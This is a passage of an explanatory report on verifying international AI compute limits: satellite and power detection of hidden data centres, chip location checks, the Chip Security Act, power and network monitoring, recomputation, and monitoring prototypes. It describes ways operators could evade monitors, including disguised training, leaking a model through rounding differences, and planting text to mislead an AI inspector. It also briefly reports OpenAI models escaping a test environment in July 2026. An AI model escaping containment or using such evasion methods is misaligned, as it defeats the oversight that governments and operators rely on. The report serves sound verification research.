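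Satellite detection becomes unreliable for data centres below about 10 MW, which can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or a supermarket. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2025 test by Joshua Clymer, whose image classifier recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. Four is a small sample, and they acknowledge that their 10 MW limit rests on this one analysis of public data. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

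Electricity records can help find data centres, which draw nearly constant power day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock, and the United States alone has at least 137 cryptocurrency mining sites, with a combined capacity of about 10,000 MW. A steady load of 10 MW is therefore only a reason to look at a site more closely. A load of 0.1 MW is too small to stand out from those of millions of ordinary businesses.

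The table shows the estimated number of data centres of each size and how long a site would need for two training runs, at 40% of peak speed. The counts come from a 2023 study by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim and are probably too low, partly because data on China are poor.

| H100s at the site | Power | Data centres worldwide above that power | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP |
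|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 335 to 1,325 | 3 days | 9.5 months |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Between 1,325 and 30,000 | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 10,000 to 30,000 | 9.5 months | 79 years |

Satellites would work reasonably well for policing a limit of 10^26 FLOP, because a site small enough for them to miss would need most of a year or longer to reach it. They would be much less useful for enforcing the MIRI draft, because a site with 1,000 H100s could exceed the draft's compute cap within a month. A million missing chips could also form more than 60,000 clusters at the draft's limit of 16 chips each.

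Satellites are especially useful between rivals because they don't need the cooperation of the country being observed. Aircraft can take sharper pictures but need access to its airspace, and inspectors can read electricity records only if the utility hands them over. Permits and company documents were among Epoch's main sources, but a government could withhold those too to keep a site secret.

#### Why detection fails first

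Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that detecting hidden chips is the part of enforcement most likely to fail as thresholds fall. Inspectors who track new chips or supervise a monitored site already know the chips exist, but those looking for a hidden site have to rely on clues. Smaller sites leave weaker clues and could be in more buildings, so inspectors would have more places to examine. If they miss a site, they are supervising only the chips that owners chose to declare.

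If the compute needed for training falls to a third each year, as the MIRI draft assumes, the smallest site that inspectors have to worry about would shrink from 10,000 H100s to 1,000 in about two years. Faster chips would shrink it further. Spreading training over many small sites also weakens any rule based on cluster size.

Koopmanschap and Barten think a government could hide even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though the upper end would be difficult. A cluster of 100,000 could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in a month, so a determined state might be able to break even a fairly high limit.

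Their ranking is less certain than it looks, because they assume that tracking and on-site supervision would work as designed. If China refused to open its chip factories to inspection, tracking could fail before detection did. The authors also don't recommend putting most research money into detection, since progress may be easier in other areas.

### Timing a chip's reply

Location verification means checking that a chip is still where it should be after delivery. IAPS, an AI policy think tank, found in *Location Verification for AI Chips* that export officials had no reliable way to learn where chips ended up, and that measuring signal delays was the most promising remedy.

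A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip sends back a reply signed with its own cryptographic key. The server measures how long this takes. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond, and the message has to go there and back, so:

greatest possible distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

A reply after 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,000 km of the server. It may be much closer, because cables take detours and equipment adds delay. For example, if a chip belongs in Kuala Lumpur and the server is there too, a reply within 10 milliseconds rules out China, because the nearest part of Hainan, China's southern island province, is roughly 1,900 km away. A reply after 30 milliseconds proves little, since the chip could have moved or the network could have been busy, and the server would have to try again.

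The researcher Erich Grunewald describes the same timing method in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, which reports a successful demonstration on H100s. According to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, timing should need only an update to the chip's built-in software, and fewer than 500 landmark servers could give good accuracy worldwide. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* lists a satellite positioning receiver on the chip as another option, but that would require extra hardware.

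#### How accurate it is

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* puts the median error in locating a chip at about 60 miles (100 km) when a dozen or more servers reply. The foundation, which supports the bill of that name, considers this enough to identify the country almost every time. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) puts the error at about 20 miles in the best case, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That would be enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not Singapore from the Malaysian data centres just across the strait.

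Timing also cannot show who is using a chip. A Chinese company could rent chips in Malaysia, and the chips would pass every location check. Voltgrid News warns that well-resourced adversaries might make a chip appear to be in a permitted place. The weak point is the chip's secret key, which someone with physical access may be able to extract. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying each chip by small differences in its hardware instead of a secret key. Their prototype re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small tests.

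CSET recommends timing checks for most chips, because they are cheaper than physical inspections, and a small number of inspections to make cheating riskier. If an operator had moved 5% of its chips and could make the missing ones pass the timing check, an inspector who looked for 60 chips chosen at random would still have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing.

### Nvidia's software and China's objections

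In 2025, Nvidia announced optional software for its chips, mainly to monitor their temperature, power use and general health. Reuters' sources said it could also estimate a chip's location from the delay in reaching Nvidia's servers, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia has built location tracking tech*. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require the tool, now called Fleet Intelligence, for "neoclouds" (companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States. Operators will use it to prove to American export officials which chips they have and where they are.

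The tool covers just over 100,000 chips so far, about half a percent of the 20.2 million in Epoch's data. Nvidia has not given a start date, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the company has disclosed no penalty for operators who refuse. Nvidia's technical description limits attestation, the signed proof that a chip is genuine and unaltered, to its two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, so the older H100 and H200 are excluded. Researchers have already demonstrated location checks on H100s, so this exclusion looks more like a limit of the product than of the chips.

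Operators may accept Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool if it helps them get chips. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, a reseller with a hub in Malaysia, said his company would adopt the tool if that helped to win approvals, though he also worried about delays for honest customers (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

Chinese officials have been hostile to location checks on chips. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, and pointed to American lawmakers' calls for tracking features. Nvidia replied that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025). A location check cannot turn a chip off, and customers install Nvidia's software themselves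 and can read its published code. But a Chinese data centre would still be sending information about its hardware to a company under American jurisdiction, and Chinese officials have no comparable way to check chips in the United States.

### The Chip Security Act

The U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) would turn location checks from one company's policy into American law. The bill, which Republican Tom Cotton introduced that May, would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on every advanced chip before export. Licensed exporters would also have to report credible signs that someone had diverted a chip or tampered with it.

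Later House versions of the bill set a slower timetable and allowed more flexibility. The Foreign Affairs Committee approved a rewritten text by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026 (FastDemocracy, *Chip Security Act*). In June its sponsor, the Republican Bill Huizenga, offered a version as an amendment to the annual defence bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). The amendment gives the department 210 days to report on the available methods, 270 to propose rules and a year to finish them. If the president signed it in December 2026, the final rule would be due in December 2027.

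Under the House text, exporters would need a "chip security mechanism" that can show whether someone has illegally diverted a chip to a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. Timing checks would qualify, as would regular on-site audits or statements from a trusted American company that keeps control of the chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, says audits would suit data centres that are not connected to the internet. The department could also keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user.

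Chips inside the United States are exempt. The duty arises when someone exports a chip or transfers it abroad. A chip already in a foreign data centre would therefore probably fall outside it until the chip moved or changed hands, although the department could still record it. The Commerce Secretary could waive the requirements if they both put American companies at an undue disadvantage against foreign chips and harmed national security.

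The House text of the bill does not require kill switches or geofencing (a lock that stops a chip working outside a set area), but it does not ban them either. It says only that nothing in the law may be read as directing the Secretary to require them. Opponents often describe the bill as a demand for kill switches, while supporters go too far the other way in the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which says the bill explicitly forbids them.

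*Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a Townhall article by a former congressman, repeats the Semiconductor Industry Association's warning that the proposed mechanisms are "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". That objection is weaker now that Nvidia requires a similar tool, and a company that distrusts timing checks could use audits. The article also notes that after Congress put satellites under arms-export rules in 1998, foreign makers advertised satellites free of American parts. Buyers could turn to untracked chips in the same way. But unlike the 1998 law, which restricted sales, this bill adds a check to sales that remain legal. It also asks the department whether chips with such checks could qualify for looser export rules.

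The Senate's version of the defence bill had chip provisions, but the version the House passed had none comparable (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval negotiators needed to include the Act in the final version (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). Eastland's sources said the text had changed little. Both chambers still have to pass the defence bill and the president has to sign it. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. The Korea Times reported that, as of November, the administration had commented to lawmakers on the chip measures but had not endorsed them.

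### Registries, bank records and whistleblowers

The chip registry that the Act allows would be the largest official one yet, but it would cover only exports subject to American rules. An agreement between rivals would need a registry that also listed chips in the United States and China's own Huawei chips. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, seven include a registry of chip locations and six would track production, so that inspectors could check the registry against the number of chips made.

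Even a registry that accounted for 99% of 20.2 million chips would miss about 200,000. If those chips all worked and were as fast as H100s, they would have enough computing power for seven training runs of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. Inspectors would therefore need other ways to learn what had happened to the missing chips.

Financial records are one way to find AI chips, though only two of the eight proposals include them. At 2025 prices, 10,000 H100s would have cost over $300 million and 1,000 about $31 million. A site with 1,000 chips may look ordinary from above, but a payment of that size leaves records at banks, insurers and suppliers. Investigators would need access to those records, and a foreign government could refuse it.

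Workers can reveal a hidden site regardless of what its cooling looks like, and five of the eight proposals would protect whistleblowers. Small sites have fewer workers who might come forward. National law would also do little to protect an engineer whose own government was running the site. That engineer would need asylum abroad, as the MIRI draft proposes.

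## How a monitor could check what chips are used for

A monitor that knows where a data centre is must still find out what its chips are doing. The operator of a site in China with 10,000 H100s might say that it spent the past 30 days running finished models for customers. At 40% of peak speed, the chips could have performed about 10^25 FLOP in that time. To confirm that the site had kept to the MIRI draft's training cap of 10^24 FLOP, American inspectors would have to account for at least 90% of the computing. With a cap of 10^26 FLOP, they could leave much more of it unaccounted for.

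Inspectors need to confirm that a cluster ran no training above the threshold, while learning as little else as possible. The operator could prove compliance by disclosing everything, but a rival could then copy its model weights, training data and methods. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper for the research organisation RAND, divides the task at a known site into two checks: that the chips did the work the operator declared, and that they did no other large job.

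### Inspectors and cables

On-site inspections could start almost immediately. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe visits in which inspectors count the chips, look for signs of tampering and install cameras to record any removal of chips. The host would have to admit foreign inspectors, who would learn the building's layout and what equipment it holds. The inspectors still could not see what the chips were computing. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, points out that harmless and dangerous training runs need the same hardware and differ at most in their code and data.

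Inspectors could limit what chips can do by restricting the cables that connect them. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange updates to its parameters, while chips that run a finished language model mostly send out text. Scher and Thiergart suggest fast links within a group of, say, 128 chips and very slow links to everything outside it. If each chip generates 2,000 tokens a second at four bytes per token, the group needs to send out only about one megabyte per second. To train a model with 70 billion parameters across several groups in the ordinary way, each group would have to share about 140 gigabytes of updates after every step, which would take more than a day and a half at that speed.

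One group of 128 H100s could still train a model by itself. At 40% of peak performance, it would reach 10^24 FLOP in seven and a half months, but 10^26 would take 62 years. The method requires no access to the operator's code, but someone has to check that nobody adds a cable. It also works only as long as training over slow links is inefficient, and researchers keep reducing how often chips need to exchange updates. MIRI suggests a more drastic option, chips that can only run finished models. Some companies already sell chips specialised for this, but a determined state might be able to train on them, so designers would have to block training deliberately.

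### Reading the power supply

Training adjusts a model's parameters as well as making predictions, and this extra work leaves a recognisable pattern in the power a chip draws. The pattern includes a brief dip while the chip applies the adjustments, because it is then mostly waiting for memory.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, took nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as power, temperature and memory use, once a second. They recorded 1,404 jobs on nine models of chip and built a program that recognised training with 98.2% accuracy. They then devised 20 families of methods for disguising training. Accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest disguises that were new to the program. The program also wrongly flagged 3% of the jobs that were not training, so a site with 10,000 such jobs would produce about 300 false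 alarms. A monitor could reduce these by requiring stronger evidence, but would then miss more real training.

An operator that controls the chip's software could replay readings from an innocent job, so Rahman and Tajdari assume that some hardware protection prevents this. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided relying on the chip's own readings by clamping a probe around the power cables of one H200. Their detector used five seconds of data to distinguish training from other AI work and from non-AI computing, with 97% accuracy. Disguising the training made it 28% to 69% slower.

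The best disguise mixed updates that changed only a few parameters into long stretches of ordinary use. A detector developed using other disguises but not this one caught it 48% to 88% of the time. Adding a rule to detect the power dip raised that to at least 98%. But Gargiulo and Kulp wrote the rule for this disguise, and an operator could try a different one.

Their results may not carry over to frontier training either. They tested one chip, and every training recording contained at least one complete update. With a batch of 16 million tokens, Llama 3.1 405B would take about six seconds per step on the 16,384 H100s that trained it, so a five-second recording could miss the update altogether.

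A single power meter for the whole building would be easier to install. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) describes how, when many chips pause together, a site's power use can fall from nearly full to 20–25% within seconds and recover as quickly, whereas demand from users varies at random. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) proposes software that tracks the rhythm of a training run in a site's power data, even when the rhythm drifts and smaller jobs run in the background. The software has worked on simulated power records but has not been tested on real ones, because none were available.

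Power readings reveal far less than the code would, but they can still expose sensitive information. Gargiulo and Kulp cite attacks in which researchers used physical signals from chips to reconstruct a model's design, its weights or users' text. A monitor would therefore have to restrict what data left the site.

### Adding up the chip-hours

Even a perfect training detector would not show whether a run had exceeded the threshold. Baker and colleagues propose checking this with compute accounting. The monitor counts the available chip-hours, for example with electricity meters, and subtracts those accounted for by declared work.

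The site with 10,000 H100s had 7.2 million chip-hours in its 30 days. Suppose the operator declares work that took 8 × 10^24 operations, and the monitor thinks efficient chips could do it at 45% of peak. An H100 at full speed performs about 3.56 × 10^18 operations an hour, so the declared work explains:

8 × 10^24 ÷ (0.45 × 3.56 × 10^18) ≈ 5 million chip-hours

The other 2.2 million chip-hours would be enough for a secret training run of 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, a little more than DeepSeek-V3's training took. But if the chips had run at only 31% of peak, the declared work would account for every hour, and there would have been no secret run.

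Baker and colleagues note that utilisation can range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work, the hardware and the programming. The monitor could help honest operators reach the assumed efficiency, or check whether each job's power pattern matches its description, but sizeable errors might remain. Operators could also inflate their declarations by listing the same job twice, so the monitor would have to look for duplicates and confirm that the declared work was real.

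### Shavit's logged snapshots

Shavit designed a scheme in which the chips themselves keep evidence of what they trained. It relies on hashes, short codes computed from data. Anyone who later receives the data can check that they produce the same code, but the code does not reveal them. The scheme works as follows:

1. At random moments, software built into the chip pauses it and copies the part of the model in its memory. This copy is a snapshot.
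2. The chip computes a hash of the snapshot and stores it where the owner cannot alter it. The owner keeps the snapshot itself.
3. The developer keeps a transcript of the training run, with the data in order, the settings and full copies of the model saved along the way, called checkpoints. At first the monitor receives only hashes of these.
4. Inspectors choose chips at random, check their serial numbers, look for tampering and read the stored hashes.
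5. The developer loads the transcript into a cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. Software there checks it against the hashes, re-runs parts of the training, and reports only whether the transcript is genuine and the run was legal.

The snapshots have to come at random moments because an owner who knew the schedule could swap in a harmless model just before each one.

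Inspectors need to examine only enough chips to find one that took part in an illegal run. Suppose the threshold is 10^25 FLOP and a company owns 100,000 H100s. Snapshots from the first 10^25 FLOP prove nothing, because the developer could have stopped there, so the calculation concerns a run that continues for another 10^25 over 30 days. At full peak speed, Shavit's cautious assumption, that takes about 3,900 chips, or 3.9% of the company's stock. If each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average, 95% of those chips will hold at least one. The chance that a randomly chosen chip holds evidence is then about 3.7%, and checking 62 chips gives:

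1 − (1 − 0.037)^62 ≈ 90%

Real training runs below peak speed and so needs more chips, which makes it easier to catch.

Shavit estimated that monitoring runs of this size would take 232,000 checks a year in a world with ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. That would require 232 inspectors doing 1,000 checks each, fewer than the 280 inspectors the IAEA had in 2021. Epoch AI now counts 20.2 million frontier chips, which would double the number of inspectors needed, and a threshold of 10^24 FLOP would multiply it by another ten.

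The scheme also needs chips that can keep such logs reliably, and many existing chips may not be suitable. Chips also do other work, such as climate modelling, and Shavit knew of no straightforward way to distinguish that work from training. He proposed exempting some chips until someone found a way. The power-based classifiers of 2026 may now partly solve this problem.

### Re-running a sample

A monitor can also use recomputation, the last step in Shavit's scheme, to check work that the chips did not log themselves. The developer divides the declared run into segments between checkpoints and commits to them with hashes. The monitor then picks segments at random, reruns each from its starting checkpoint on the declared data, and checks whether the result matches the next checkpoint.

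If 1% of the segments are false, re-running 300 at random finds at least one with this probability:

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%

The number of segments a monitor must re-run depends on the share that are false and hardly at all on the size of the run. If a run of 10^26 FLOP is divided into 100,000 equal segments, 300 of them contain 3 × 10^23 FLOP, which about 87 H100s could repeat in 100 days. If 0.1% of the segments were false, the monitor would have to re-run about 3,000 to find one with the same confidence.

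Checking a sample of segments from a training run is unlikely to catch a false record confined to one segment. A developer could join records of two different runs so that only the segment at the join was false. If there were 100,000 segments, checking 300 of them would have a 0.3% chance of finding it. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend also running tests that take little compute on every segment, such as looking for sudden jumps in the weights.

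A developer might also invent a transcript that leads to the right model from the wrong data. To make this harder, the monitor can require the initial weights and the order of the data to be random in a way it can check. It can also test whether each checkpoint has "memorised" the data it was supposedly trained on last. Malicious code labelled as training could load finished weights hidden in the data, so inspectors would have to confirm that the code really trains a model.

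Nobody has proved that these defences stop every forgery, but the developer has to commit to a transcript before knowing which tests the monitor will use, and Shavit suggests that monitors keep some tests secret. The defences are weaker for reinforcement learning, which developers increasingly use, because the model produces its own training data as it learns, so nobody can fix the order of that data in advance.

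A monitor can recompute the declared work to confirm that it produced the declared result, but it still needs the chip-hour accounts to check whether the chips did anything else.

#### Why honest re-runs do not match exactly

Two runs of the same program can give slightly different results, even if nobody has tampered with either, because computers round numbers. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds the result to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two fours first, the total is 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. An AI chip keeps more digits, but it adds a huge quantity of numbers in an order that can vary from run to run. In training, each step builds on the last, so the differences grow.

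The monitor therefore has to accept results that are close enough, and keep segments short so that the results do not drift far apart. The tolerance has to be large enough that honest developers rarely fail, but small enough that a dishonest developer cannot hide changes within it. Even if an honest segment fails only once in a thousand checks, a check of 300 segments has a 26% chance of at least one false alarm.

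When chips run finished models, engineers can largely remove the random differences by holding constant the hardware, the low-level code and the number of requests processed together. DeepSeek has published code that does this for its V4 model, apparently with little loss of speed. For training, Baker and colleagues cite experiments in which the random differences were small compared with the signs of cheating, but only in some settings.

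### A gateway for everything that leaves

A monitor could check an operator's declarations against a record of the data that pass through the site's cables. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for a gateway that would handle all traffic between a data centre and the outside world.

Data travel in packets, each with contents and a header that holds technical details. An operator could hide messages in the header or in the timing of the packets, so the gateway would overwrite the parts of the header that could carry a message and release packets on a fixed schedule. It would then hash the contents and send only the hashes to the monitor. Later, the monitor could pick some hashes at random and ask the operator to supply the original data to a secure facility, where software would re-run the work.

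If one side chose the random numbers in the new headers, it could use them to send a message. Each side therefore commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the gateway combines the two. Passive optical splitters, which divide a beam of light, give each side a copy of the signals it needs to check. The operator can then confirm that the monitor receives only hashes, and the monitor can confirm that the gateway used the agreed numbers, without either having to trust a processor that the other controls.

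Both still have to be sure that data cannot leave by another route, such as a hidden radio. The gateway also would not stop a secret training run inside the building. The finished model would be hard to get out, but the operator could still send instructions in and use the model there, as long as the results were short enough to smuggle out.

The largest leak comes from rounding differences, which keep re-runs from matching exactly and let an operator hide about 0.1 bits of information in each token a model generates. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a site with 200,000 busy chips, each generating 2,000 tokens a second, could leak 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. On the same assumptions, the site with 10,000 chips would need about 46 days. These figures assume the worst case, in which the operator controls every answer. Exact re-runs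 would prevent most of the leak.

Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. No one has yet tested the design in hardware.

A monitor could detect a secret training run by tapping the traffic between chips. Baker and colleagues describe devices that record a random sample of this traffic. But a tap on a single server might have to handle 100 gigabytes a second, enough to fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds. Tapping the links between individual chips would be harder, because they carry roughly ten times as much traffic and manufacturers would have to redesign the connections. Nobody has yet worked out how to prove from such samples that a cluster ran only the declared program.

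### Controls inside or beside the chip

Some recent AI chips offer "confidential computing", which lets two parties run an agreed program on secret data and see only the result. The chip signs the result to show which program produced it. Stronger versions could let a chip issue a certificate for every job, stating which model, data and code it had used. A monitor could then learn more than it could from any outside sensor, but it would have to trust the chip's designer and manufacturer.

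Under a system of offline licences, a chip would slow down or stop unless it regularly received a signed licence, which the monitor would grant only if the chip's certificates showed legal use. The chip would not need an internet connection, since someone could bring the licence to the site. If the monitor refused to renew, the chip would keep running until its last licence expired. For the site with 10,000 H100s, licences would therefore have to last less than three days to keep a forbidden run below 10^24 FLOP.

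Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs, would move these tasks to a separate secure processor next to the AI chip. The processor could save copies of the chip's memory, compare them with the declared work and control which other chips the AI chip can exchange data with. In some designs, the enclosure destroys the chip if someone tries to open it. Scher and Thiergart say engineers could add one version to existing chips.

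Such features have a poor security record. Baker and colleagues note that a graduate student broke a certified Intel security module with a laptop in 2020, and that 55 weaknesses came to light in comparable Intel and AMD technology in 2024. A government with physical possession of the chips could do much more. Software updates can fix some flaws, but flaws in the circuits can only be fixed by replacing the chips. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

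### AI inspectors that forget

Most of these methods end with someone examining secret code and data in a trusted cluster. Baker and colleagues suggest that an AI agent could do this work. The two sides could instead write a fixed program, but they would have to foresee every trick. Human experts could follow up on what they found, but they would remember the secrets afterwards.

Both sides would approve the AI agent and load it into the cluster. It would read the developer's code, carry out whatever tests seemed useful and report only whether the run was legal. The operators would then erase its memory. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit, so a thousand inspections would reveal only a thousand bits, while a one-terabyte model contains eight trillion.

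Each side would have to trust that the other had not trained the agent to favour its own side. The developer could also plant text in its files to mislead the agent. Baker and colleagues wrote in 2025 that it was unclear when agents would be capable and reliable enough for this work. Agents have since become much more capable, but incidents such as the escape of OpenAI models from a test environment in July 2026 suggest that reliability will be harder to achieve.

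### Back doors, leaks and tampering

Operators have reason to fear that a monitoring device contains a back door for spying or sabotage. Baker and colleagues propose that all countries use the same simple, published design and that operators be allowed to take apart random samples. Operators could also keep the devices off the internet so that no one could send them a command to fail.

Separate monitoring devices would be easier for both sides to trust than AI chips. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues consider it infeasible to check the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. Monitoring devices do not need the latest chipmaking methods, so the two sides could make them together in an older factory. Licences pose a different risk, because whoever issues them could shut down a rival's data centres by refusing one. An agreement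 could require several parties to approve a refusal, or let the operator's country issue the licences while the monitor only observed.

Leaks are most likely where the two sides bring secrets together to check them. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that both sides would build and guard. Baker and colleagues describe how the two sides could divide control of such a centre. The monitor would supply and guard the computers, while the developer would search people as they left, shield the room against radio signals and limit how much data could leave. Harack and colleagues also advise governments to keep AI data centres away from military equipment, so that inspectors would have less to see.

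The monitor also has to guard against tampering. An owner with unlimited access to a chip can probably get past its defences eventually, but Shavit expects most physical attacks to leave damage that a later inspection would find. A large training run would involve many chips, which makes tampering more likely to be caught, and seals and cameras would increase that risk.

A large deception would also require many people to stay silent. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed more than 1,200 to its Gemini models. Baker and colleagues propose that employees regularly visit an office the monitor controls, so that a whistleblower would not stand out. This protection would be weaker if a government used a small group that it watched closely.

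### Combining the methods

Since each method has gaps, Baker and colleagues combine them into six layers:

- security features in the chips
- network taps
- power and other sensors, with recomputation
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- the work of national intelligence agencies

Each of the six layers could in principle cover the whole task, including the search for hidden sites, so a cheat would have to defeat them all. But some layers would sometimes fail together. A chip flaw that lets an owner forge certificates might not affect a power sensor, but compromising the trusted cluster that analyses data from the taps and sensors would make both unreliable.

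Harack and colleagues focus on two ways to produce hashes of everything a data centre computes. One uses the confidential computing already in some chips, and the other uses new network hardware, much like the June 2026 gateway. In both, the neutral data centre checks the original data later. Running both would give two sources of evidence that rely on different hardware. Their plan is meant to work even if developers can train across many small sites and need much less compute than today.

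| Method | How soon it could be ready | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|
| On-site inspections and cameras | Almost immediately | Scher and Thiergart |
| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | With little preparation | Baker and colleagues |
| Devices outside the chip | Perhaps several months of focused work | Harack and colleagues |
| One version of FlexHEG | Under two years to design and test | Scher and Thiergart |
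| New functions inside chips | Several years | Harack and colleagues |
| Checks on rules for data-centre computing as a whole | Not possible in 2025, possible after five years of serious effort | Harack and colleagues |

The estimate of several months covers designing, building and installing the devices. A working system would probably take longer, because Baker and colleagues list analyzing network data and detecting forged training records among the open research problems. They expect that a capable cheat could get around the technical layers until there is substantial progress on these problems. Scher and Thiergart likewise think most of the methods they reviewed need years of research, but they add that governments could often do without these methods if they were willing to allow more intrusive inspections.

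If governments wanted an agreement sooner, they would have to rely mainly on inspectors, informants and spies, supported by cable limits and power meters. That might be enough to enforce a threshold of 10^26 FLOP at known sites, where a violation would occupy thousands of chips for months. It would be much less convincing for MIRI's far lower cap.

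## Prototypes and test sites built so far

Only a few teams have started turning these methods into installable equipment. The best documented are Amodo Design, a hardware engineering firm, and Lucid Computing, a start-up. Neither has published results for a complete monitoring system, but Amodo has tested some of the parts. Its measurements give a first idea of the hardware that monitoring would require and the computing time that would be lost.

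### Amodo's tests

Amodo Design is building a pilot that combines network taps with recomputation on a rack of Nvidia H200s, according to its announcement, *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. The pilot uses DiFR, a method that re-runs a finished model and checks its answers while allowing for rounding differences. The pilot could show that the chips were running the model the operator declared, but it does not re-run training. In the announcement, Amodo did not say who pays for the pilot or whether outsiders will attack it.

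#### Recording the traffic

A tap is only useful if the device behind it can hash data as fast as it arrives. Amodo aimed for 400 gigabits per second, a common speed for links between racks in AI data centres. A link at that speed carries about 50 gigabytes a second, and up to 595 million packets a second at the minimum packet size.

Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing* reports that a server with a 32-core processor could hash traffic as fast as it arrived when packets were 1,500 bytes or larger, which Amodo considers realistic. None of the methods kept up with 64-byte packets, so an operator might get data past the recorder by flooding the link with tiny packets, unless the agreement forbade them. The two fastest hash methods rely on a secret key, which suits a device that the monitor controls. BLAKE3, which needs no key, reached full speed only with packets of 9,000 bytes.

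Amodo's approach would need roughly one recording server per link. If each chip has its own 400-gigabit link, as is common in H100 clusters, a site with 10,000 chips would need about 10,000 servers to record its internal traffic. The AI chips themselves would take up 1,250 servers. Recording only the traffic that enters and leaves the site would require far fewer recording servers.

Smaller devices may be possible. Cankaya points out in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that automated trading systems already use taps built from field-programmable gate arrays, chips with reconfigurable circuits, and that these can handle 800 gigabits a second or more. Amodo plans to try such chips next. Meanwhile, data centres have begun installing links of 1.6 terabits a second, four times as fast as the one Amodo tested.

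#### Wiping the memory

Amodo has also tested a way to prove that a machine has erased its memory. If a monitor could make a whole site do this from time to time, the erasure would delete any secret, half-trained model there.

The monitor sends the machine a short random number, and the machine must use it to compute enough data to fill its memory. The monitor then requests the contents of random locations and allows one millisecond for each answer. Amodo's processor could compute about 40,900 hashes in that time, but recalculating a missing value would take at least 65,536, so a machine that had stored something else in that memory would answer too late.

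Filling the memory this way is slow because the machine must calculate many intermediate values that it cannot keep. For 130 gigabytes of memory, the first version would have taken 61 hours. Amodo Design then divided the memory into small sections and filled them in parallel. Amodo's *Memory Wipes* estimates that this method would take 43 minutes for a server tray of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips.

The disks take much longer to fill. Amodo's one-terabyte drive had an advertised speed of 4,000 megabytes a second but averaged about 160, so filling it took an hour and 35 minutes. A GB200 tray with 15 terabytes of disk space could need more than a day. Amodo scaled up both GB200 estimates from smaller hardware. It tested the basic procedure, including the disk, on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap hobbyist computer.

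All the machines at a site would have to be wiped at the same time, or the operator could move the secret model from one to another. A daily wipe of 43 minutes would therefore take up 3% of the site's computing time, while a daily wipe that included the disks would leave no time for work. Amodo is considering designs that keep the disks outside the trays.

### Lucid's test site

Lucid is setting up its site inside a government-funded research institute in Europe, which it has not named. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes two servers with eight H100s each, which will run the institute's normal work while monitoring equipment checks three claims:

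- Where the chips are. A small secure computer in each server starts before the rest, checks the built-in software and gives the server an identity that inspectors can match to a physical place.
- What they are doing. The operator signs a list of jobs, and a separate machine compares it with power and network readings.
- Which model they are running. The chips use confidential computing to sign a statement of what is loaded.

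The institute's own security specialists will attack the system, using a test plan they write without showing it to Lucid. The results will be published under rules agreed beforehand, even if the system fails. This independence makes the results more credible than a developer's tests of its own product. Planned attacks include replacing built-in software, forging the chips' signed statements, faking power readings and tampering with the equipment.

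Lucid has set targets for the 18-month project. The system should estimate computation from power use with an error of at most 10%, and detect when someone moves a chip without permission or when network traffic exceeds an agreed limit. Lucid also has to fix every serious vulnerability that the attackers find. Lucid has not yet published any results.

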